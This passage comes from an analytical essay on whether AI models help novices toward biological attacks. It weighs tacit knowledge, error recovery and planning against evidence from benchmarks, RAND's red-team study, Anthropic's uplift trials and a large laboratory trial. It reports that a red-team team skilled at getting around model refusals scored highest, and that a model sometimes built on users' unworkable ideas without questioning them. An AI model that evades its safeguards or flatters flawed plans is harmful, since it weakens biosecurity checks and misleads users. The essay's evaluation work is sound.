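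They therefore sort know-how by how long it takes to acquire instead of why it is hard to express. Their scale runs from routine execution to expert judgment. They estimate that routine execution, which means following documented instructions and making fewer mistakes with practice, takes days to months to acquire. Expert judgment, which includes adapting a procedure and working out why it has failed in an unfamiliar way, takes months to years. They agree with their opponents that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, and that learners often need mentors who are hard to find. But they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so counting on people's inexperience is a poor security strategy.

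Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach because training materials are easy to find, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures still work when the user makes some mistakes. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems, and that teenagers have done genetic work at home.

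Jefferson and colleagues had used iGEM to argue the opposite. Senior academics usually guide the teams closely, and students who already have biological training tend to do most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work during the project gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to both learn the basics and apply them. A researcher who followed two other teams watched them go through many rounds of failed experiments. Many of these failures came from unreliable biological parts, which would have caused problems for experts too.

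Both readings of iGEM are fair. The competition shows that large numbers of young people can acquire laboratory skills in supervised teams with a working laboratory, but not what a person could do alone with a chatbot. The degree figures have the same weakness, since each graduate had years of teaching. They do show that the skills are common, which raises a question about SecureBio's position. If basic skills were enough for a biological attack, hundreds of thousands of people could already carry one out, and attacks would have to be rare for some other reason, such as a lack of people who want to commit them.

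The learning times on SecureBio's scale are also estimates by scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Experienced scientists may underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees did at first. Experts can also overestimate the difficulty. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay by Olvera based partly on interviews with biosecurity experts, compares biology to a trade learned by apprenticeship and reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can move small amounts of liquid accurately. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that ordinary coordination is enough for most such work. Even if Olvera's figure is right, 50 attempts at a small movement can fit into a few days, which is compatible with SecureBio's estimate for routine skills.

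### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that some know-how takes years to acquire. They disagree about whether an attacker needs it, partly because they have different tasks in mind. Jia and colleagues discuss whether non-experts could complete the laboratory work of producing a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a whole weapons programme, in which the later stages need other skills and someone has to fit the stages together. Basic skills might be enough for the laboratory work but far from enough to produce a weapon. Outsiders cannot easily check what the simplest route requires, because a public account of it would be dangerous.

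The sides also differ on whether the history of state programmes applies to small groups. One can argue that it applies even more strongly to them, because if trained staff with a government's money and extensive instructions needed five years and the original team's help, an amateur should do worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in 2012 that the same obstacles held back smaller efforts, including South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo's, and that secrecy made these obstacles worse by restricting the flow of knowledge.

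The opposing argument is that states were attempting something harder than a novice would. A factory that moves its jacket production to another country has to make thousands of identical jackets with new machines and new workers, and may well need the old team to come and help. Someone who wants to sew one wearable jacket at home doesn't face most of those problems, so the factory's troubles would be a poor guide to that person's chances.

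Evidence from small groups would be more relevant, but there are too few cases to settle the question. Even if one in ten such groups could succeed, five attempts would all fail more than half the time. The reader who disagreed with Olvera also thought that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent, so other groups might do better.

Old cases may also make the work look harder than it is today. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, which users now need only be trained to operate. Olvera found that even the most sceptical experts expected AI-guided robots to eventually make laboratory expertise easier to transfer, though today's automated laboratories still need experts to set up each new procedure.

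### Observations that would favour each side

Practice should help if novices mainly lack routine skill. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners set a sleeve at their first attempt. If every beginner has a 30% chance at each attempt, about 83 will have succeeded at least once after five attempts, even if nobody improves. If instead 30 beginners can already do it and the other 70 lack something that repetition doesn't teach, the total will stay at 30. A trial that allows one attempt gives the same result in both cases. Recording every attempt over several weeks can distinguish them, and a steep rise in the number who have succeeded would favour SecureBio's view.

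Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view predicts that personal contact will teach beginners know-how that text cannot. To test this, researchers could give every beginner a correct manual for making a jacket and a chatbot, and let half of them also work beside a tailor for a few days. If most of the others still failed after weeks of practice while those with the tailor succeeded, the missing know-how would be the kind people learn from each other. Researchers could also move the task to a workshop with different machines. If beginners with the same manual and the same amount of practice made far fewer jackets there, adapting to the site would be a serious obstacle in its own right.

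Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to base policy on this kind of observation, and proposes that researchers watch scientists who use AI in their experiments to see what problems they meet and how they solve them. Such studies would show how experts handle bad advice, but researchers would need to compare experts with novices to learn whether inexperience affects how people handle it.

The reanalysis of Active Site's laboratory trial gives some early evidence both for and against this view. Rodriguez and colleagues traced some failures at the bench to unworkable plans. They found that the models had often given wrong advice on a step that people do entirely at a computer, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier. But the participants went ahead with the faulty plans, as one would expect if novices cannot judge the advice they receive. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models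 from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. With those models, more novices should reach the bench with a workable plan, and a new trial could measure their hands-on skill more directly.

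## The view that novices fail because they cannot spot and fix errors

Complex work rarely succeeds at the first attempt, even for trained staff like those in the Soviet case. People who see error recovery as the bottleneck think experts finish because they can work out from a failure what to change, while a novice may repeat the mistake or give up.

Two people who are equally likely to succeed on the first attempt can have very different chances of succeeding within several attempts. Suppose a tailor and a beginner each have a 30% chance of setting an unfamiliar kind of sleeve at the first attempt. The tailor works out what went wrong each time, so the chance rises to 60% on the second attempt and 90% on the third. This gives the tailor about a 97% chance of succeeding within three attempts. A beginner who simply tries again, with the same 30% chance each time, has a 66% chance, or less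 if they keep making the same mistake.

### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

To recover from an error, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause and choose what to change. Suppose a beginner is making a jacket, and one sleeve twists when the wearer raises an arm. If they never try the jacket on, they will sew in the lining without noticing the twist. If they do see it, they still have to work out whether they cut the cloth at the wrong angle or set the sleeve too far forward, and then decide whether to unpick the seam, cut a new sleeve or start again.

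A chatbot probably helps least with noticing errors, because people seldom ask about a fault they haven't seen. It can suggest checks to make before each step, and it can examine a photograph if the user thinks to send one. It helps more with diagnosis, because it can compare the user's description with what it has learned about similar faults. Its advice on correcting the fault depends on facts only the user has, such as how much cloth is left.

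Suppose half of the beginners who set a sleeve badly notice in time, 40% of those find the cause, and 70% of those choose a repair that works. Then 14% recover. A chatbot that always identified the cause would raise this to only 35%, because half of the beginners would not notice the mistake in time to ask about it, and 30% of the others would still choose the wrong repair.

### Tests of diagnosis

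Most of the published evidence concerns diagnosis. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which researchers mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, virologists with PhDs wrote and validated 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, and tried to make them impossible to answer with a web search. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the test gives no partial credit.

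Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise. But the virologists could not consult colleagues, which they might do in a real laboratory.

The strict scoring understates the experts' ability. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets all six right, and so the whole question, only about 22% of the time. At 90% per statement, that rises to about 53%. A large gap in test scores can therefore come from a moderate difference in judgment.

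Scores have risen quickly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, November 2026) gives results for 13 models whose weights anyone can download, on tests that include a revised VCT and two similar SecureBio tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. All 13 models beat the expert reference score on the human pathogen test.

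| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 2025 | 322 | 22.1% | 43.8% |
| VCT, 2026 version, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens, 2026 | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |

The last three rows cover only downloadable models. Among closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's notes on the company's safety tests. SecureBio points out that experts often answer only some of the questions, so the expert scores are a rough standard.

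The UK's AI Security Institute uses open-ended questions instead, so models have to write an explanation rather than choose one. The questions simulate common problems in experiments, and other language models mark the answers. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The best models' lead of almost 90% is relative to the experts' scores, so if the comparison is with biology, they scored a little over 80%.

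In all of these tests, someone has already noticed the fault. An expert has also decided which details to mention and, on a multiple-choice test, listed the possible answers. The designers of the ProtocolQA test put artificial errors into published laboratory instructions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) object that these errors may not resemble real ones and that a real user could look up the correct instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company has since used TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find and fix real errors in instructions that experts wrote.

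Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative than most such tests, but think high scores are much harder to interpret than low ones. A model that cannot diagnose a fault from an expert's description is unlikely to help a novice with it, whereas a model that succeeds with the expert's description may still fail when the description is poor.

The AI Security Institute has tried to narrow this gap with questions that combine photographs with the kind of wording a novice would use. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three tasks. Models first beat experts on these questions in mid-2025, about a year after they first beat them on the written ones. Part of that delay may be due to the difficulty of interpreting images rather than to novices' wording. In these questions, too, the novice has already noticed a problem and photographed the relevant thing.

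### What novices fail to see

Research on expertise suggests that novices often describe problems badly. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by visible features, such as a slope or a spring, while the PhD students grouped them by the physical principle needed to solve them. By analogy, a beginner might tell a chatbot that a sleeve "looks wrong", while a tailor would report the direction of the creases, which helps identify the cause. A good chatbot can ask about the creases, but it then relies on the beginner to observe them correctly.

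People with little skill also struggle to judge whether work is good. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) found that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Some of this gap is a statistical effect, since people with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves. But the weakest students in grammar were also worse at grading other people's answers, and they did not lower their opinion of their own answers after seeing better ones. A novice given a correct diagnosis and a wrong one may similarly struggle to tell which is correct.

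The study by Zhang and colleagues offers mixed evidence on whether models can make up for novices' difficulty in spotting and fixing errors. Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. Without models, their scores hardly changed as they spent more time on a question, so they were not correcting themselves. With models, scores improved over time on most task sets. On the VCT, novices scored only 5.1% without models but beat the experts with them.

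This fits the estimate that models led participants to correct major errors much more often. However, that estimate comes from participants' written responses, which were longer in the AI arm and often seemed to contain model-written text, so some of the corrections may have been the model's own. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer can hinder a user more than a refusal, because a refusal prompts the user to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer raises confidence and wastes effort. Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial similarly went ahead with faulty plans from models.

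### Recovering from blockers in published computations

A study of harmless computer work shows how much AI can speed up recovery when faults are easier to see. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers and get the published result. An agent is a model that can run commands itself instead of only giving advice. After the best agents reached nearly perfect scores, the researchers ran a small randomised study to measure how much an agent helps people do similar work.

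Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five with only ordinary web resources. Two or three people attempted each paper, with at least one in each condition. Each of the 50 sessions had a three-hour limit.

After adjusting for differences between papers and people, Nadgir and colleagues estimated that sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Their standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio may be higher, since five of the 25 sessions without the agent ran out of time and none of the sessions with it did. The agent mainly saved time. People matched the published result in 18 of 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of 25 without it, and the five sessions that ran out of time more than account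 for that gap of three.

The researchers also counted blockers, meaning obstacles that delayed the work or forced a change of approach, such as missing software or a broken file. In the runs the agent completed alone, it at least partly resolved all but 2 of 114 blockers. People working without it left 11 of 60 unresolved. When the agent and a person met the same kind of blocker on the same paper, the agent recovered more fully in 11 cases, the person in 6, and they tied in 22.

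These results are weak evidence about novices. All five participants had master's degrees in data science and were co-authors of the paper, so they knew the work and may have hoped for a particular result. The agent also did everything after the initial setup in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions. The study therefore mostly compares a person's work with an agent's, and an agent cannot take over laboratory bench work in the same way.

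Computers also make many faults obvious. A program that lacks a component usually stops and shows an error message, which the agent can read within seconds. The agent did worse with faults that produced no message. In one session it ran the code on the wrong sample of data, and in another it used the wrong settings because it had misread its instructions. A person had to step in both times. A novice might have accepted the result because the program had run without an error message.

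Novices also could not rely on the agents' stated confidence to spot errors. In separate tests without people, five agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged only 32% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The same tests give some evidence on the last part of recovery, choosing what to change. Agents that found the cause of a problem and made a targeted fix succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches, which suggests it did not arise only because agents rewrote code when the problem was harder.

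### A separate bottleneck or a form of tacit knowledge

Jia and colleagues count the diagnosis of unfamiliar failures as expert judgment, which would make error recovery an advanced form of tacit knowledge rather than a separate bottleneck. But some parts of error recovery seem easier to convey in words than others. Models' test scores suggest that much of diagnosis can be put into words once someone has described the fault. Noticing a fault is more of a perceptual skill, which people develop by seeing many good and bad examples. Correcting it may also require manual skill.

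If novices notice errors but cannot explain them, current models should already help a great deal. But if novices don't notice the errors, a model that is better at diagnosis will add little unless it also gets them to check their work.

A trial could give novices different hints after a failed attempt to test whether they struggle to notice an error, diagnose it or fix it. Suppose a tailor watches 400 beginners set a sleeve badly and randomly assigns them to four groups. The tailor tells the first group nothing, the second only that there is a fault, the third its cause and the fourth exactly what to change. If the groups' success rates at the next attempt are 20%, 50%, 55% and 60%, most of the benefit comes from learning that there is a fault. If they are 20%, 22%, 55% and 60%, most of it comes from learning the cause. If even the fourth group reaches only 25%, the beginners probably lack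 the hand skill to make the repair.

Without such hints, researchers would need to record, for every attempt, whether the participant thought it had worked before learning the result, what cause they suspected, what they told the model, what advice they received and what they changed. A beginner who calls a twisted sleeve finished has failed to notice the error. One who sees the twist but blames the wrong seam has misdiagnosed it. One who makes the right change but puckers the cloth again lacks hand skill.

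Counting attempts is not enough to test whether novices fail because they cannot spot and fix errors. Hong and colleagues found that people with access to AI models needed fewer attempts and less time to succeed at one laboratory task, growing cells. They may have recovered from errors faster, or prepared better and made fewer errors.

Keeping the record could also change the result, because asking people whether an attempt worked prompts them to check it. Researchers could ask only a random half of the participants and see whether that half recovers from errors more often. Some faults would still be hard to classify because their cause lies in an earlier step. For example, if a sleeve fits badly because the beginner cut the body too narrow a week before, finding the cause requires understanding how the steps affect one another.

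## The view that planning and joining the steps is the hardest part

People who see integration as the main obstacle think dangerous projects mostly fail at the connections between steps. Someone has to choose and order the steps, find time, money and equipment for each, and make sure each one produces what the next one needs.

A person can be good at every step of a task and still fail to plan and join the steps. A cook who can roast a chicken, bake bread and make a custard may not manage to serve all three at one dinner, because they need the same oven at different temperatures. A weapons programme requires far more coordination than a meal, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on how organisations share knowledge and coordinate work fits this view.

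### Plans on paper and joining in practice

A written plan can settle which method to use, the order of the steps and what to buy. For a jacket, it can also specify that the lining must match the body of the jacket. But the person making it has to measure the body they have made, which may not be the size the plan assumed, and cut the lining to fit. Integration therefore continues until the last step. A trial that scores written plans covers only the integration done before the work starts, and a trial that gives people ready-made tasks, as Active Site's did, covers little of the integration done before or during the work.

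Researchers could estimate how much harder joining the steps makes a task by comparing tests of single steps with a test of the whole task. Imagine a tailor hands beginners correctly prepared pieces for each of the four steps of making a jacket, and 80% of them pass each step. If the steps were independent, about 41% (0.8⁴) would pass all four. If only 15% of similar beginners finish a jacket when they start from uncut cloth, something between the steps accounts for most of the gap. Differences in talent can't explain it, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, which would push the share who pass all four above 41%. Tiredness or lack of time could explain some of it.

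The trials of written plans don't make this comparison. They measure how good a plan people can write with and without a model, so the reader has to infer how much of the difficulty lies in joining the steps. OpenAI's 2024 trial is even less informative on this point because its five stages were scored separately.

### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Fifteen teams of three planned a biological attack on behalf of a fictional group with particular aims and resources. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Twelve of the teams formed the main comparison, with three assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models from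 the summer of 2023. RAND suggested that each of these teams include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then met for two days to discuss their reasons and scored them again. RAND combined the biology and operations scores by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. An attack needs both parts, and this formula limits how much a good half can make up for a bad one. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The formula does not measure whether the two halves fit together, so two halves that each score 5 give a total of 5 even if they don't, unless the judges lowered their marks for that reason.

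The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With only 12 teams, the study could not rule out a moderate effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND counted as satisfactory.

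The scores depended more on who was in the team than on whether it had a model. Three additional teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, which makes them the closest to novices. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around models' refusals and scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute its result mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Its score is not quite comparable, because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

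The low scores are compatible with the view that planning is hard, since people with relevant training and many hours of work could not write a satisfactory plan. But the scores don't show that joining the steps was the hard part. If it had been, one would expect each half of a plan to score well separately and the whole to score poorly, but the biology scores were themselves low, averaging 4.13 without a model and 3.38 with one. RAND also acknowledges that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers and that the exercise's design may have held them back.

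The result for models is out of date, and it was narrow even in 2024. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary web searches. Users of the other had to spend time checking its answers. When RAND announced the study, it said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state groups. Walsh (2024) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this may overstate the results, because the study tested only people's ability to produce a plan.

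### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run the longest public series of trials that score written plans. In March 2025 it reported that novices who used Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices who didn't, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In its next series, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence wrote a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure.

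Anthropic describes these trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document it published with the model in April 2026. Each participant had 16 hours, spread over three or four days. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and checked 18 "critical-failure gates", where a mistake would guarantee that the whole procedure failed. Participants used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, so refusals should have been less of a problem than in RAND's study.

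| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

In the first trial, people with Opus 4.5 scored almost twice as high as the control arm of 11 people, who used only the internet. The later groups shared a control arm of six. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than that control arm, earning about 64% of the available marks compared with 37%. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

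A protocol can earn most of the marks and still be useless, because a single critical failure ruins it. An average of 4.3 failures means that people passed about 76% of the 18 gates. If the gates were independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all of them would be 0.76 to the power of 18, which is less than 1%. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. An average of 1.8 means passing 90% of the gates, which on the same assumptions gives about a 15% chance of a protocol with no critical failure. Mistakes probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so protocols with no critical failure would be more common than this calculation suggests.

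In a second trial, ten biologists spent up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview writing a broader plan for a catastrophic attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of questioning it. This is better evidence of a problem with integration than the number of critical failures, because choosing a workable approach is part of integration, while a critical failure can result from a missing fact. Specialists in weapons defence and virology who worked with Anthropic consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. The difficulty of planning therefore seems to depend heavily on expertise, which the model had not replaced.

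Anthropic tested teams instead of individuals for Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, wrote plans for an attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial, ten chemists with PhDs planned a chemical attack. The seven with the model did significantly better than the three who had only the internet, but the model could not remove some practical obstacles. A control arm of three is too small to give a useful estimate of the gain's size.

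In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All the pairs used Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that similar work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In September, Anthropic reported a repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, in which the specialists came out slightly ahead but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the others'. Every pair in both exercises used a model, so the results don't measure uplift directly. They suggest that a model can make up for much of a trained biologist's lack of specialist knowledge, at least in work done on paper, but they don't show that it could do so for a novice.

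For the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to plan an attack. The graders rated their plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and practical arrangements. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, and people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no improvement on several of these weaknesses.

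The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two scenarios and 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report in this series has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model evidently saved people a lot of time without enabling them to write a workable plan. Mowshowitz considers the improvement modest and doubts that this method would show in advance that a model could make the difference between failure and success.

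### Plans that models write alone

Trials with people are slow, so the UK's AI Security Institute developed a faster substitute. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a test in which a model writes step-by-step instructions for reaching a scientific goal. The answer might be more than 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, about ten times the length of an answer to an ordinary test question, and would take a human expert several hours to write. The model has to choose between methods and arrange the steps so that they work together, which a set of separate questions doesn't require.

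Another language model scores the plan from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements written by experts. To earn a given score, the plan must also meet every requirement for the lower scores. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail unless someone corrected it. Because one early omission can give an otherwise good plan a low score, the institute also gives partial credit for each requirement it meets.

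In one harmless example, models had to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the new trait through its pollen. The automatic marker rated 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, as feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of the passing plans from all the models and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the marker had accepted a general answer where the marking list required a specific one. Pencharz and colleagues are unsure whether that requirement mattered, so either the experts were too strict or the automatic score greatly exaggerated how many plans would work.

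The institute also gave the models relevant scientific papers. This raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 30% but made little difference to o1-preview. The stronger model's training may already have covered what was in the papers, in which case its remaining mistakes came from how it used the information.

Pencharz and colleagues suggest splitting each task into parts, marking each part separately and multiplying the parts' chances of success. This would show which parts are hard for a model, but it could make the test no longer useful for studying integration. In the jacket example, the same method would forecast that 41% of beginners would finish, but only 15% did. Marking the whole plan as well as the parts would still show such a gap.

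Models now do well on some automated tests of this kind. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long virology tasks that SecureBio and two other organisations developed with Anthropic. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower, 0.77 and 0.91, which Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned marks. In the trials with biologists, the plans always contained critical failures. Those trials used different tasks, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a high automated score as a sign that a plan would work.

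### From a better plan to a likelier success

A better plan raises the chance of success only if the people who have it can carry it out. RAND's scores cover planning alone, and Mouton and colleagues expect the laboratory work to be harder. Anthropic similarly warns that a large gap would remain between writing a protocol that earns full marks and carrying it out. The company also could not test Mythos 5's designs in a laboratory, so its graders' opinions are the only measure of whether they would work.

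Bad plans seem to stop some people who could otherwise have succeeded. In the part of Active Site's trial that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, only about half of the 56 people in the AI arm who reached the bench work had a workable plan. If all 56 had started with one and succeeded at the same rate as that half, there would have been about 23 successes instead of 12. That is probably an upper estimate, because the people who had workable plans may also have been better at bench work.

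Even a flawed plan can help someone who can learn from failure. Faults in a chain often stay hidden until the earlier steps work, so a person whose plan has four faults may need at least five attempts, one to reveal each fault and one to succeed. If a model reduces the number of faults from six to four, it saves two attempts, which may be months of work. A trial that measured only whether the plan was flawless would count both plans as failures. But this benefit depends on error recovery, because a novice who cannot tell which step went wrong may never get past the first fault.

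Participants in Anthropic's trials also had only 16 hours and no way to try anything out. A real attacker could spend months revising a plan after each failure, so the trials may make poor planning look like a bigger obstacle for a patient group than it is. Pencharz and colleagues note that the written tasks in their own test involve no trial and error either, and they think troubleshooting failed experiments is likely to be a major bottleneck in the laboratory.

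Nearly all of this evidence also comes from people with scientific training. Novices would presumably write worse plans, as the weakest of RAND's teams did, but that doesn't make planning their bottleneck, because they may be even further behind experts in lab work.

### When agents do the computer work

An agent can carry out the computer-based steps of its plan without a person, because it can pass the output of one program to the next itself. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone had about as many critical failures as those written by biologists who used it, so the biologists in that trial added little on average.

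*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialised biological software, which attackers could misuse to design new weapons. The agents could choose such tools and begin to operate them, which Lee and colleagues conclude could lower the expertise a user needs. Integration also requires someone to judge whether a tool's result suits the larger goal. The researchers call for targeted tests of whether agents can carry out design work.

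Other results suggest that models are better at single tasks than at connecting them. Mythos 5 matched some of the best specialists in the American job market on a self-contained task of analysing and designing molecular sequences within a few hours. But Anthropic found that it lost track of constraints during long sessions and missed "how errors compound across a multi-step program". Partly for these reasons, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic expects that better software around the model could stop it losing track of constraints.

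Agents raise the chance of finishing more when more of the work takes place on a computer. For example, a harmless project might have four computer steps that beginners each pass 80% of the time and two bench steps that they each pass 50% of the time. About 10% of beginners would finish. If an agent passed each computer step 95% of the time, the finishing rate would double to about 20%. Perfect computer work would raise it only to 25%, because three in four people would still fail a bench step.

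The agent may also leave the novice to make the hardest connection, which is between the design on the computer and the work in the lab. The agent can check that one program accepts another's output, but a design that passes every check on the computer can still fail in the lab.

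## Where novices failed in the laboratory trials

Few studies have measured how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, and most of those had ten or fewer participants. The main exception is Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025, which had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors, reports that it cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year. The trial is best known for finding no clear uplift, but its records of each person's progress are more useful for working out what stops novices, because they show which tasks people failed and, for one task, roughly where they went wrong.

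### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited novices in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The 127 people who took a nonverbal reasoning test at the end of the trial scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100. The participants probably learned faster than most people would.

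All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to the control arm and 77 to the AI arm. People in the control arm could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or message anyone. People in the AI arm could do the same and also use any current model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four people in the control arm later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

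Participants could use the laboratory during 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone, with no training except in safety, and could try each task as often as they liked.

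Together, the five tasks model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected for safety. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and a final task open only to people who had succeeded at cell culture. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a measurement exercise that opened late in the trial.

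Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the samples from both arms before the staff tested them. The statisticians also wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which arm.

### Few people finished in either arm

In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control arm. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost identical.

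The table compares the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial with the rates they observed. They published their assumed rates only for the core tasks.

| Task | Control arm, assumed | Control arm, observed | AI arm, assumed | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | – | 78% | – | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
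| Final core task | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| Measurement exercise | – | 7% | – | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Cloning and the final core task kept the number of people who completed all three tasks low. In the control arm, 42 people succeeded at cell culture, 14 at cloning and 9 at the final core task. At most 9 people (12%) would have completed all three if everyone had managed cloning, and at most 14 (18%) if everyone had managed the final core task instead. A model would have had to help with both tasks for most novices to complete all three.

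The same few people tended to pass both hard tasks. If success at the two had been unrelated, one would expect about two people in each arm to pass both, but at least five did in the control arm and four in the AI arm. General ability may explain part of this. People who scored 15 points higher on the reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Earlier experience of biology made no visible difference, but nobody in the trial had much of it, so this doesn't show that experience is useless.

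### Signs of a smaller benefit

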